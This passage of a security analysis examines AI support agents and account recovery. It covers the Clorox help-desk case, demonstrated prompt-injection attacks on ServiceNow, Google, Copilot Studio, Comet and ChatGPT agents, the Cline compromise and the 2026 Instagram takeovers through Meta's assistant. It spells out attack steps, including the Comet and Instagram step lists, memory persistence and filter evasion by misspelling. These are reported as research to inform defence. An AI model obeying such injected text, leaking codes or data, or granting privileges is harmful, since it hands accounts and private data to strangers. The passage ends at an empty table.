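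Clorox alleges that the caller phoned again the same day and had the same MFA reset a second time. In a third call, he had the Okta credentials reset again and then got the worker to change the phone number that received login codes by text. The complaint says nobody verified his identity during any of these calls, or sent the emails that should have told the employee and their manager about the password reset.

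The caller allegedly used this first account to study the network and choose a second victim, an employee in IT security. He then called the help desk twice more and gained control of that employee's account, which had privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take effectively all its systems offline.

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the lawsuit includes partial transcripts of three calls. In one, the caller says he has no password and can't connect, and the worker answers, "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?" If the transcript is accurate, the caller didn't need to control a recovery address, because the worker offered him the password. Alder's agent can only send a link to the address on file, so the same caller would first have to get that address changed.

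Cognizant denies responsibility. It says that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it performed them reasonably, and it blames Clorox's own security for failing to limit the attack. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The remaining claims have not been proven.

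The rules that Clorox says the workers ignored also had a weakness. From January 2023, workers were supposed to use a verification tool called MyID. If it was unavailable, they were to ask for the name of the employee's manager and the account's username. An attacker who had studied the company could plausibly know both, so a worker who followed the fallback rule might still have let him in.

Attackers use this technique, whatever the court decides about Clorox. The FBI (2025) and its partner agencies added it to their Scattered Spider advisory on 29 July 2025. The advisory describes attackers who posed as employees and convinced help-desk staff to reset a password and move the employee's MFA to a device the attackers controlled.

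### Why account recovery is harder than other agent tasks

Suppose an Alder employee logs in and asks an agent to book a train. The software can identify her and compare each tool call with her request. If the agent tries to follow a web page's instruction to forward her email, that call doesn't match her request. At the help desk, the requester's identity is in doubt. If a stranger asks the agent to remove MFA from Priya's account and it does, the call matches the request, so the comparison doesn't catch the attack.

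The story about the lost backpack explains why the writer has no phone and can't show an identity card, and such things happen to people every day. Urgency doesn't distinguish the stranger from a real employee either, because an employee locked out an hour before a deadline will also press for a quick answer. If Alder's managers told the agent to distrust anyone in a hurry, it would turn away many of the people it is there to help.

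A ticket also presents claims and evidence in the same form, as typed text. "I am Priya" is a claim, and her employee number is supposed to be evidence for it, but an attacker can type both. The number would prove the claim only if nobody but Priya could know it, and an attacker may be able to get it from her colleagues, her old payslips or anyone who has read her mail.

The last difficulty is that a help desk needs to remove MFA for legitimate users, so its operator can't forbid the action that an attacker wants. The tool call has the same arguments whether the request comes from Priya or from someone pretending to be her. A coding agent seldom needs to upload a file of passwords, so its operator loses little by forbidding that.

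Amft and colleagues owned all 71 accounts in their study, yet they permanently lost 30 of them. A thief with access to their mailbox could also have taken most of the 37 they regained. Stricter checks would have stopped more thieves but locked out more owners. To reduce both errors at once, a service needs a better way to tell owners from thieves.

### Human workers and AI agents

In the reported Okta and Clorox attacks, the attackers asked for a reset, and a worker with the authority to make it agreed. An AI agent can fail in the same way, but it may also follow hidden instructions that a worker can't see, such as white text on a white background.

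An attacker could work faster through Alder's agent than the Clorox attacker did by phone. Clorox says the attacker made at least three calls about the first employee and two about the second. Alder's agent could change an address, remove MFA and send a link while handling one ticket, without a pause in which a colleague might question the changes. If Alder then took three hours to discover the intrusion, as Clorox says its own discovery took, the attacker would have most of that time to use the account.

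An agent also removes some of the limits on scale. A human attacker can make only one phone call at a time and has to sound convincing. Waldman, a security reporter, quotes Okta's description of an earlier attacker's accent as "North American, confident and clearly spoken". With written tickets, the attacker's voice doesn't matter, and a program can send hundreds overnight. Workers may also react differently to the same story, whereas Alder's agent uses the same model and instructions for every ticket, so wording that succeeds against one employee's account will probably succeed against others.

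Repeated attempts matter for the same reason. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt had a 2% chance of success (an invented figure) and attempts were independent, 100 attempts would give the attacker an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a ticket will often refuse a near copy of it, so an attacker would have to vary the wording and might do worse than this. Alder's design gives the attacker some help, because the agent starts each ticket with a fresh context and can't look up earlier requests, so it has no record of refusing the same person ten minutes ago.

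A company can't rely on a human worker becoming suspicious by the third call, since Clorox alleges that its help desk granted the same reset twice in one day. The Okta and Clorox accounts concern only human workers, so we can't tell from them how much more often an AI agent would comply.

The agent could be safer than a human worker in one respect. It can act only through tool calls, and Alder's software could refuse every call to remove MFA until another system had confirmed the employee's identity. Clorox says its help desk workers ignored the clear instructions it gave them. An agent could not ignore a check built into the software, though a company could require the same check of its human workers.

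## Demonstrated attacks on support agents and personal assistants

A stranger who wants Priya's account can target two agents. Alder's support agent reads his ticket and acts with the company's authority. Priya may also have her own assistant, which reads her email and the web pages she visits and can act on any site where she is logged in. Security researchers have attacked commercial products of both kinds, and in most of their demonstrations they stole data. Two attacks on ServiceNow's help-desk software gave the attacker an administrator's privileges, and one on Perplexity's Comet browser gave him what he needed to log in as the victim.

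### Borrowing an administrator's authority

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to run their help desks, and Now Assist is its range of AI agents. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records, including tickets. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

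As that user, Costello filed a ticket and put instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the text of a second, confidential ticket into this one before doing its job, and to look for another agent if it could not. The administrator then asked the first agent to deal with the ticket. That agent could not edit records, so ServiceNow's software found one that could. The confidential text ended up in the ordinary user's ticket, where he could read it, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

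Two defaults made this possible. A Now Assist agent runs with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, so the payload ran with the administrator's privileges even though its author could only file tickets. Agents on the same channel also join one team automatically, which lets them find each other and hand over tasks. Costello says most administrators don't know the components behind this exist.

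The second default is more worrying for Alder because it would undo much of the benefit of giving the recovery tools to a separate agent. A payload in a ticket could make the agent that reads it ask the recovery agent for help.

In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and had data emailed out of the system. He describes these tests briefly and gives no success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but little about how reliable it is. AppOmni also has a commercial interest in the findings. On 19 November 2025, the same month that The Hacker News (2025) reported them, AppOmni (2025) announced a product that blocks injection attacks on ServiceNow's agents.

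### A separate flaw in ServiceNow

Costello also found a separate flaw, CVE-2025-12420, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) Like the other finding, it concerns Now Assist and used the record-management agent, but it involved no hidden text.

As AppOmni explains, ServiceNow lets outside chat programs connect to its software through an interface called the Virtual Agent API. The connections meant for AI agents came with the same secret for every customer. Anyone who had that secret could supply a user's email address, and ServiceNow would treat them as that user without asking for a password or MFA.

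Costello used this to pose as an administrator. He asked the record-management agent to create a new user and give it the administrator role, then used the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page to set a password for the new account. The reset worked as it should, because he had chosen the account's email address.

The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see these requests because the replies went to an address outside his control, but he could still approve them. He waited eight to ten seconds and sent a message of approval, which the software attributed to the administrator.

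AppOmni's main recommendation against hidden instructions in tickets is also to require human approval before powerful actions. This would help in that case because a real administrator would see an odd request and could refuse it. In BodySnatcher, however, the attacker was impersonating the person whose approval the agent needed. If Alder added an approval step for removing MFA, it would need to verify the identities of both the requester and the approver.

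BodySnatcher involved an unauthorised request rather than an injected instruction. The agent did what an administrator is entitled to ask for, but the way ServiceNow identified the requester was flawed, so even a model that resisted every hidden instruction would have created the account. GCVE, a vulnerability database, classifies the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges.

Nobody is known to have used BodySnatcher in a real attack, according to Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026). TechInformed reports that ServiceNow fixed the flaw months before it was made public. In AppOmni's opinion, BodySnatcher is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far.

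### An agent that passes for a trusted colleague

Google develops its Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents, in a public repository on GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Anyone can report a problem there or propose a change, called a pull request. One Google agent sorted these proposals, and a second, more powerful agent reviewed code. Only trusted members of the project could call the second agent, by starting a comment with its name.

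*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the sorting agent posted its comments through a user account with collaborator status. If a stranger could get the agent to post the right comment, GitHub would treat it as a trusted member calling the reviewer. Lisichkin, who works for Pillar Security, built a lab copy of the setup to test this.

At first the sorting agent ignored Lisichkin's payloads. It had instructions to apply the project's rules for contributors, and his text had nothing to do with them. So he wrote an orderly proposal that met the rules and presented the call to the reviewing agent as the next step in the procedure. The sorting agent posted the comment, and the reviewing agent started work on Lisichkin's prompt.

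The review agent could run any command on the machine that hosted it, so Lisichkin could use it to take a temporary credential from that machine. The credential let him edit other people's comments and approve changes as GitHub's automation account, but not change the project's code. He worked out how an attacker could use this access to make it look as if a colleague had asked for a review of a malicious change and the agent had approved it. Google declined to pay a reward because a person would still have had to accept the change into the project.

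The weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added two more agents to the repository. One analysed problem reports from the public, and the other wrote code to fix the problems when a trusted member asked. The first agent again used the collaborator account, which let it call the second. The second held longer-lived credentials, including a key to Google's cloud services. Its one safeguard was a filter that allowed only commands beginning with one of two program names, but one of those programs can launch others. Lisichkin recorded a video of an attack that used a problem report to steal the collaborator account's access token.

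It is unclear how much damage this could have done. Lisichkin could not tell from outside whether the token allowed changes to the main code. Google told him that the cloud key belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub, and that changes in the repository had to pass an internal review before reaching Google's own codebase.

Pillar calls the case the first practical exploitation of one agent by another in a real production system. The setup was live, and another researcher had previously got the real sorting agent to print a test phrase, but Lisichkin ran his first attack on a copy. Nine months earlier, Costello had already led one ServiceNow agent to recruit another.

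A help desk would have much the same weakness. Suppose Alder's software accepts requests to remove MFA only if they come from a staff account, and the agent that reads tickets has a staff account so it can write notes. The check passes whenever the agent makes the request, no matter who wrote the text that prompted it.

### An inbox open to everyone

Zenity Labs, the research team of a security company, tested an agent that, unlike Alder's, could write to outsiders.

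In October 2024, Microsoft published a video of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without writing code. The agent watched an inbox, looked up each customer's history and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica with the same kinds of tools. The replica started work whenever it received an email from any sender. It could search a file listing the representative for each account, read records in a Salesforce customer database, and send email.

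The researchers first emailed the agent an instruction to send them the names of its data sources, and it did. A similar email got them a list of its tools, including an internal search tool that Microsoft's platform had added. According to a second Zenity Labs post, they then used these names to request the whole file of representatives, which the agent sent. When they asked for the customer records, it emailed as many as would fit in one message. The attack did not require anyone at the company to click on anything.

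An attacker normally can't see what his payload does inside the victim's software. In this attack, he could learn from each reply what to ask for next, so he needed only the inbox's address to start. Stolen customer records could also help him pass a help desk's identity checks later.

Zenity attacked its own replica of McKinsey's agent, and the replica's file of representatives held about ten rows. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) stresses that the agent was a replica and expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, many of which it says exaggerate. That caution is fair for the scale of the theft, but the evidence for the weakness in the platform is stronger because Microsoft reproduced the behaviour and rated it critical.

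The number of real agents open to the same attack is less certain. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that a stranger could reach over the internet, but some may have had no valuable data or no way to send it out. Zenity also found hundreds of systems that automatically turn incoming emails into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. If a programmer had connected the coding assistant Cursor to Jira, an attacker could use a malicious ticket to instruct Cursor to collect passwords and keys and send them back.

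### The victim's own browser

Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can open pages, read them and fill in forms for its user. In July 2025, Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that the assistant did not separate the user's request from the text of the page. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, set out an attack that starts with a comment on the discussion site Reddit:

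1. The attacker posts a comment with his instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The victim opens the discussion and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page.
3. The assistant reads the hidden instructions along with everything else. It opens the victim's account page at Perplexity and copies the email address.
4. It goes to a variant of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treats as a different site, so the existing login doesn't apply. There it asks to log in with the victim's email address, and Perplexity sends a one-time code.
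5. It opens Gmail, where the victim is already logged in, and reads the code.
6. It posts the email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

After one click by the victim, the attacker can log in to the victim's Perplexity account if he uses the code before it expires.

Browser rules that stop one website from reading another did not stop the attack, because Comet's assistant opened each site as the user would, with the user's logins. The attack worked even though the attacker had no access to Gmail.

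This demonstration is the closest of them all to an attack on account recovery. The emailed code was for an ordinary Perplexity login, but a password reset link also relies on access to the user's email, and an assistant that can read one message can read the other. Perplexity sent the code to the right address and had no sign that anyone but the owner was reading it.

Priya could lose her Alder account in the same way even if Alder's support agent makes no mistake. The stranger asks for a password reset in her name, and Alder sends the link to the address on file. If her AI assistant then reads a web page or an email containing the stranger's instructions, it can pass the link to him. If her account has MFA, he still needs her second factor.

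Brave was developing its own browsing assistant, so it had an interest in finding fault with a competitor's. Trail of Bits, a security company that Perplexity had hired to test Comet before launch, had found much the same weakness three months earlier. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes five attacks. Each began when a user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and each copied the contents of the user's Gmail to the attacker's server.

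One page was disguised as a site that needed protection from abuse and required the assistant to copy text from a second page, which redirected it to Gmail. Another was presented as a page split into pieces, one of which was really the mailbox. The most elaborate attack used two pages. The first contained a fake message from the user, apologising for picking the wrong page and giving the assistant permission to share personal information with the attacker's site. The second page relied on that permission.

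The testers accidentally misspelled several words in a fake system warning, and the attack worked. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as a fraud and ignored it. A company therefore can't conclude that an agent is safe because it refuses one wording, since the same attack might work with different spelling.

### An email that ChatGPT remembers

OpenAI lets users connect ChatGPT to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and other services. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware found that an attacker could exploit these connections by sending the user an email containing instructions for ChatGPT. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how ChatGPT read the email when the user asked for any task involving the inbox, then followed the instructions and sent private data to the attacker. The user did not have to open the email.

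OpenAI had already tried to prevent this. In earlier attacks, researchers got ChatGPT to add stolen data to the end of a web address, so OpenAI stopped it from altering addresses it found in a message. Babo's email therefore supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them in order, without altering any of them.

Babo also made the attack persistent. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from using its stored memory in a chat after it had used a connected service, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connected service afterward. When the user shared a legitimate-looking file that Babo had prepared, ChatGPT saved two rules in its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The second was to record anything sensitive the user said. From then on, ChatGPT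 carried out the attacker's task before answering any question, even in new conversations.

In another version, the email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same email to each address. An attacker could use this method to spread the attack through a company.

Some secondary accounts exaggerate Radware's finding. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* wrongly claims account takeover in its title. Radware demonstrated data theft and tampering with ChatGPT's memory, and the attacker influenced what ChatGPT did for the victim but never obtained a login. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) repeats the takeover claim, and its AI-generated summary adds that thefts had already occurred, although Radware reports only demonstrations.

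The method could also have extracted a one-time code from a mailbox, since a code is a short string of digits, but Radware did not demonstrate this. Radware told OpenAI that an improved version succeeded 100% of the time, but did not give the number of attempts.

### What the vendors changed

| Attack | Tested or reported | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, by Zenity Labs | 21 February 2025 | Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April 2025 and paid $8,000 |
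| Comet, by Trail of Bits | April 2025 | Perplexity says it closed the gaps before launch |
| Comet, by Brave | 25 July 2025 | Perplexity made a first fix within two days |
| Now Assist, by AppOmni | 2025 | ServiceNow called the behaviour intended and updated its documentation |
| ChatGPT, by Radware | 26 September 2025 | OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025 |
| BodySnatcher, by AppOmni | 23 October 2025 | ServiceNow changed the shared secrets and removed the record-management agent, with the fix in place by 30 October 2025 |
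| Agent Development Kit, first pair of agents, by Pillar | 2 June 2026 | Google had hardened the repository by 9 July 2026 |
| Agent Development Kit, second pair of agents, by Pillar | 5 June 2026 | Google had removed the agents' workflows by 2 July 2026 and confirmed a fix on 21 July |

Perplexity's head of security credits Trail of Bits with helping to close the gaps before launch, but Brave still carried out a successful attack in July. Brave tested the first fix on 28 July and found it incomplete. On 13 August, Brave's attempts failed and the vulnerability appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

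Microsoft's fix may have a similar limit. Zenity confirmed that its own emails no longer succeeded, but Microsoft did not give it details of the fix. Zenity inferred from its tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program that recognises and blocks likely payloads, and it expects other wordings to get past.

Later events give this view some support. *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports another Copilot flaw, in which text typed into a form led the agent to email customer data to an attacker. Salesforce's Agentforce had a comparable weakness in a public form for potential customers, which required no login. Similarly, in Radware's earlier ShadowLeak attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT, an email with nearly invisible text made the research agent leak data from Gmail. OpenAI patched the flaw in early August 2025,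 according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Babo reported ZombieAgent the following month.

ServiceNow instead repaired BodySnatcher by withdrawing the shared secret and the agent, and Google repaired its second pair of agents by removing the workflows. Attackers can't get around these repairs by rewording the payload, because its targets are gone. But the customers or the project lost a function they had been using, and AppOmni warns that ServiceNow's customers can build an equally powerful agent themselves.

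ServiceNow kept the default settings that allowed Costello's ticket attack. It has a reasonable argument for this, since customers can require approval for powerful tools and put agents in separate teams. But agents join the same team by default, and a warning in the documentation protects only the administrators who read it.

### Criminal use

The attacks described so far were all demonstrations by researchers. The clearest case of real misuse involves Cline, an AI coding tool, and began with an agent that read reports from strangers.

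On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to their GitHub repository to sort users' problem reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that a stranger could exploit this to obtain the credentials Cline used to publish new versions of its software. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* describes the first step, a payload in a report's title that led the agent to install the attacker's software. The sorting job shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published new versions, so an attacker could plant files there for the publishing job to load.

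Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February 2026. On 17 February, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, any developer who updated the program also received OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking for it. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline said it had found no evidence of exposed user data and that OpenClaw was not malicious.

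Cline's own security advisory confirms that an unauthorised party obtained a publishing credential and released the program. The evidence that the attacker used prompt injection is weaker. It comes from outside investigators, and the AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" used this technique.

Accounts of the timing differ too. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) places the exploitation eight days after Khan's disclosure. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker found a test Khan had left public and used it before his disclosure. Both can be right if the attacker stole the credential before 9 February and used it on the 17th, when it was still valid. Willison (2026) blames Cline for not acting promptly on Khan's private report.

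Like Alder's agent, Cline's read text from anyone, ran without supervision and had a path to something valuable. However, the attacker wanted to publish software and did not take over any user's account.

Searches of the public web also provide evidence of real use. Forcepoint searched for common opening phrases of injection attacks. Its *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* sorts the payloads it found by purpose: committing financial fraud, destroying data, stealing the keys that programs use to log in to services, and blocking AI agents from content. Account recovery is not among these purposes. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports hidden instructions on live websites.

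Google searched a large public archive of web pages for prompt injections. According to daily.dev's summary of Google's report, most of the instructions were pranks, attempts to influence search results or simple experiments, and their sophistication was low. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The examples in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* range from a request that the agent write like a bird to an instruction to delete every file on the user's computer. These are counts of attempts and don't show how many agents obeyed. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

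None of these investigations describes a confirmed crime in which attackers used hidden instructions to take over an account through its recovery process, but they would probably miss one. Searches of public web pages don't cover private mailboxes or help-desk queues, and a search for stock phrases won't find a payload written as an ordinary procedural note. If the attack worked, the company's log would show a normal password reset, and the victim might never learn that an agent had read the attacker's text. The Instagram takeovers of 2026 did involve account recovery, but that leaves open whether the attackers needed hidden instructions.

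## The Instagram account takeovers of 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had given the assistant much the same job as Alder's support agent. The attackers typed their requests openly into a chat, so the case is a good test of whether an account takeover through an AI agent requires prompt injection.

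### The attack

Meta extended the assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts in March 2026. The assistant could reset passwords as well as give advice. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the attack, quotes the slogan "Solutions, not just suggestions" from the assistant's product page.

On 31 May, instructions for abusing the assistant began to spread on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers released there, and Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, quotes a news account of one posted on X. Together they give the following steps:

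1. The attacker uses a VPN, a service that makes his connection appear to come from somewhere else, to place himself near the target's home town.
2. He starts a password reset for the target's account and chooses to chat with the assistant.
3. He asks it to link a new email address to the account.
4. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address.
5. He types the code into the chat, and a button for resetting the password appears.
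6. He sets a new password and logs in.

404 Media quotes the request from one of the videos. The attacker gives a username and an email address, asks the assistant to link them, and promises to pass on the code. He doesn't claim special authority or tell the assistant to ignore its rules. According to Dagens PS's Swedish report *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, the news site TechCrunch checked that the code arrived in the attacker's mailbox.

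Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the company's explanation. Locked-out users could ask the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, to email them a reset link. The software should have rejected the request if the address they gave did not match the one on the account. Because of a bug "in a separate code path", it sent the link even when they did not match.

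Meta describes a link, but the videos show a code followed by a button. It is also unclear whether the assistant replaced the address on file or only sent the reset elsewhere, though the result was the same for the victim.

### What the one-time code proved

The attackers passed a real check in step 5, but it was the wrong one. Suppose a requester $r$ wants to get into account $u$ and offers the email address $e$. Emailing a code is good evidence that he owns the account only if two things are true:

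$$\text{controls}(r, e) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{on file}(e, u)$$

Entering the code proved only that the attacker could read the mailbox he had just named. The system did not check that the mailbox belonged to the account, so anyone with an email address could pass.

At Alder, a stranger who knows only Priya's name needs two calls to get this far, whereas an attacker on Instagram needed only a username and one short chat.

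The assistant seems to have given some weight to users' locations. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that it relied on location, and quotes Meta's earlier boast that its systems recognised users' devices and familiar locations "better than ever". But a familiar location is weak evidence of identity, because a VPN can imitate it and many people mention their home town in public posts.

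Some attackers may have faced a stronger check. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats a claim by the security blog The CyberSec Guru that Meta sometimes asked for a video selfie, and that attackers used an AI video generator to make one from the victim's public photos. The blog is the only source for this claim, and Meta's letter does not mention it.

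### How long it lasted and how many accounts it affected

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, a little over six weeks later. Both dates are uncertain. According to The Decoder, The CyberSec Guru traced the first mention on Telegram to late March, soon after the assistant's wide release. According to the same article, Meta shut off the vulnerable functions on the evening of 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem.

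Meta's spokesman Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only just noticed, and people selling stolen usernames have a reason to say that their method still works.

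Meta told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. It gave a figure of 37 for Nebraska. That count covers users who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords had been reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised party had probably entered. Meta calls the 37 "an upper bound" because some of these users may have been recovering their own accounts.

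News reports differ on whether the same caution applies to the national figure. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from This Week in Security, was the first report of the Maine notice and gives the total as "at least" 20,225. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* uses both "at least" and "upper bound". "Upper bound" is right if Meta counted every state the way it counted Nebraska.

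Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, cite a larger number from internal Meta documents, which show that the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts and that the attackers breached 20,000 of these. In the other 14,000 cases, the attacker may have reset the password but failed to log in. That would fit Meta's definition of the smaller group, but nobody has confirmed it.

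The documents also record that more than 3,500 accounts had their usernames taken over and changed. This is probably the best evidence of theft, because an owner who had forgotten a password would have little reason to rename the account. Short usernames are also valuable. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers told their Telegram followers the short usernames they had stolen would sell for more than half a million dollars in total.

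Sources disagree about how hackers got into the best-known hacked account, that of the Obama White House, which had been dormant since 2017. Someone posted pro-Iranian images on it. Isaac and Tan attribute this to the flaw in the support tool, and Straight Arrow News' *Obama’s White House Instagram account among thousands exposed in hack* counts the account among the 20,225. According to The Next Web, Meta confirmed that hackers had got into the account but disputed that they had used that flaw.

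### Whether two-factor authentication held

The Decoder reported at first that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication (2FA). Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address had allowed them to complete 2FA. Meta says in its letter that a stranger with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA. The hackers behind the Telegram video also told their followers that the method failed against every account with multi-factor authentication.

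Meta has an incentive to understate the damage, and hackers showing off a method would want to exaggerate its power. Both say 2FA worked, which is fairly strong evidence that it did.

The early reports probably mistook the code in step 4 for a second factor. The assistant sent that code as part of recovery, before the attacker had a password. The weakest second factor Instagram offers is a code by text message, according to Krebs on Security, so a new email address would not have redirected the login codes.

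Meta's total of 20,225 can't show whether attackers also took over accounts with 2FA. If Meta counted every state as it counted Nebraska, the total excludes all of those accounts. The video selfies, if attackers really used them, might have given them another way in.

### What Meta changed

Meta says that on 31 May it disabled the tool and cancelled every reset link that had come through the faulty path. It then made all potentially affected users authenticate again. The Maine filing gives 19 June as the date Meta notified them. Some people who had lost accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

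The internal documents describe a narrower response than the letter does. Meta's staff agreed "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. According to the documents quoted by Isaac and Tan, all other entry points would remain available. The documents and the letter are consistent if the experiment was the tool that Meta told Nebraska it had disabled, but someone who read only the letter would probably imagine a bigger shutdown.

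Meta promised that before relaunching the tool, it would make the software check the email address against the account's existing information. That check would stop this attack, but it would also turn away an owner who has lost access to her old mailbox, unless Meta has another way to confirm her identity.

It is uncertain whether the tool is back. In September 2026, Dagens PS reported that the same function was about to reach more countries. But the article, published three months after the Maine filing, still described the number of stolen accounts as unclear, so it is weak evidence for a relaunch and no evidence that Meta had made the repair.

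No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the incident by early October 2026. The Nebraska letter and the Maine entry are official records, but Meta supplied their contents, and no independent party has publicly tested its explanation of the bug.

Meta has a case for automating recovery. It told Isaac and Tan that its AI agents had raised the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025. The figure is Meta's own, covers the year before the assistant was available to everyone, and leaves out the accounts that attackers later stole through the assistant.

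### Whether it was prompt injection

Many people called the takeovers prompt injection. The Decoder did, arguing that a language model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction. So did Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Guardian. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, wrote that the attack "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection.

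Willison's account is closer to the facts. A real owner who had lost access to her email could have typed the attacker's message word for word, so nothing in the text made it malicious. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have correctly treated the message as a request from the person using the chat. Meta had built the assistant to act on such requests.

If Meta had used an ordinary web form with fields for a username and an email address, and the same comparison had failed, the attacker would have received the same reset link. The form would have had no language model to inject instructions into.

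This doesn't quite rule out injection, because Meta's letter does not describe the assistant's instructions. If the assistant was instructed to refuse unfamiliar addresses and the attackers persuaded it to accept one, then the model failed as well as the software. But that would be hard to reconcile with the videos, in which the assistant agrees to a short, polite request on the first attempt.

A second trick in circulation at the time would be a better candidate for prompt injection. According to The Decoder, The CyberSec Guru said attackers were getting Meta's AI to enter a so-called development mode during Facebook's recovery process, then giving it false evidence that someone had hacked the account. Using text to get a model to drop its ordinary rules is direct injection. But this report too comes from a single blog, and it doesn't establish that anyone lost an account that way.

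Meta says the tool "functioned as intended". Stone told Isaac and Tan that some internal back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. This explanation fits the videos well, but it defines "the tool" narrowly, leaving out the software that carries out the tool's requests. Customers see a single assistant, so the distinction doesn't matter to them if it gives their account to a stranger.

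Meta's explanation doesn't resolve Willison's main objection, which is to giving a support bot the power to transfer an account from one person to another in a single exchange. Meta had so few safeguards between the chat and the account that a single bug was enough to allow takeovers.

Schneier expects Meta to have blocked this tactic, but says that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for the job. This is a good argument against letting a model judge who owns an account. It fits the Instagram case less well because, according to Meta, the model's judgement wasn't the safeguard. A working comparison of addresses would have stopped the request however it was worded.

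Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. The Next Web instead contrasts the assistant with a human support worker, who it says would have verified the caller's identity. Goldin's comparison is more plausible, because the Clorox allegations make it hard to assume that a human would have done so.

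### Instruction failure and authorisation failure

The argument over the name matters because two different failures are possible, and they need different fixes. In an instruction failure, the model treats text as an instruction from someone it should obey when it came from someone else. In an authorisation failure, the system carries out a request without establishing that the person asking is entitled to it.

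| Case | Did the model mistake whose instruction it had? | Did the system establish the requester's right? |
|---|---|---|
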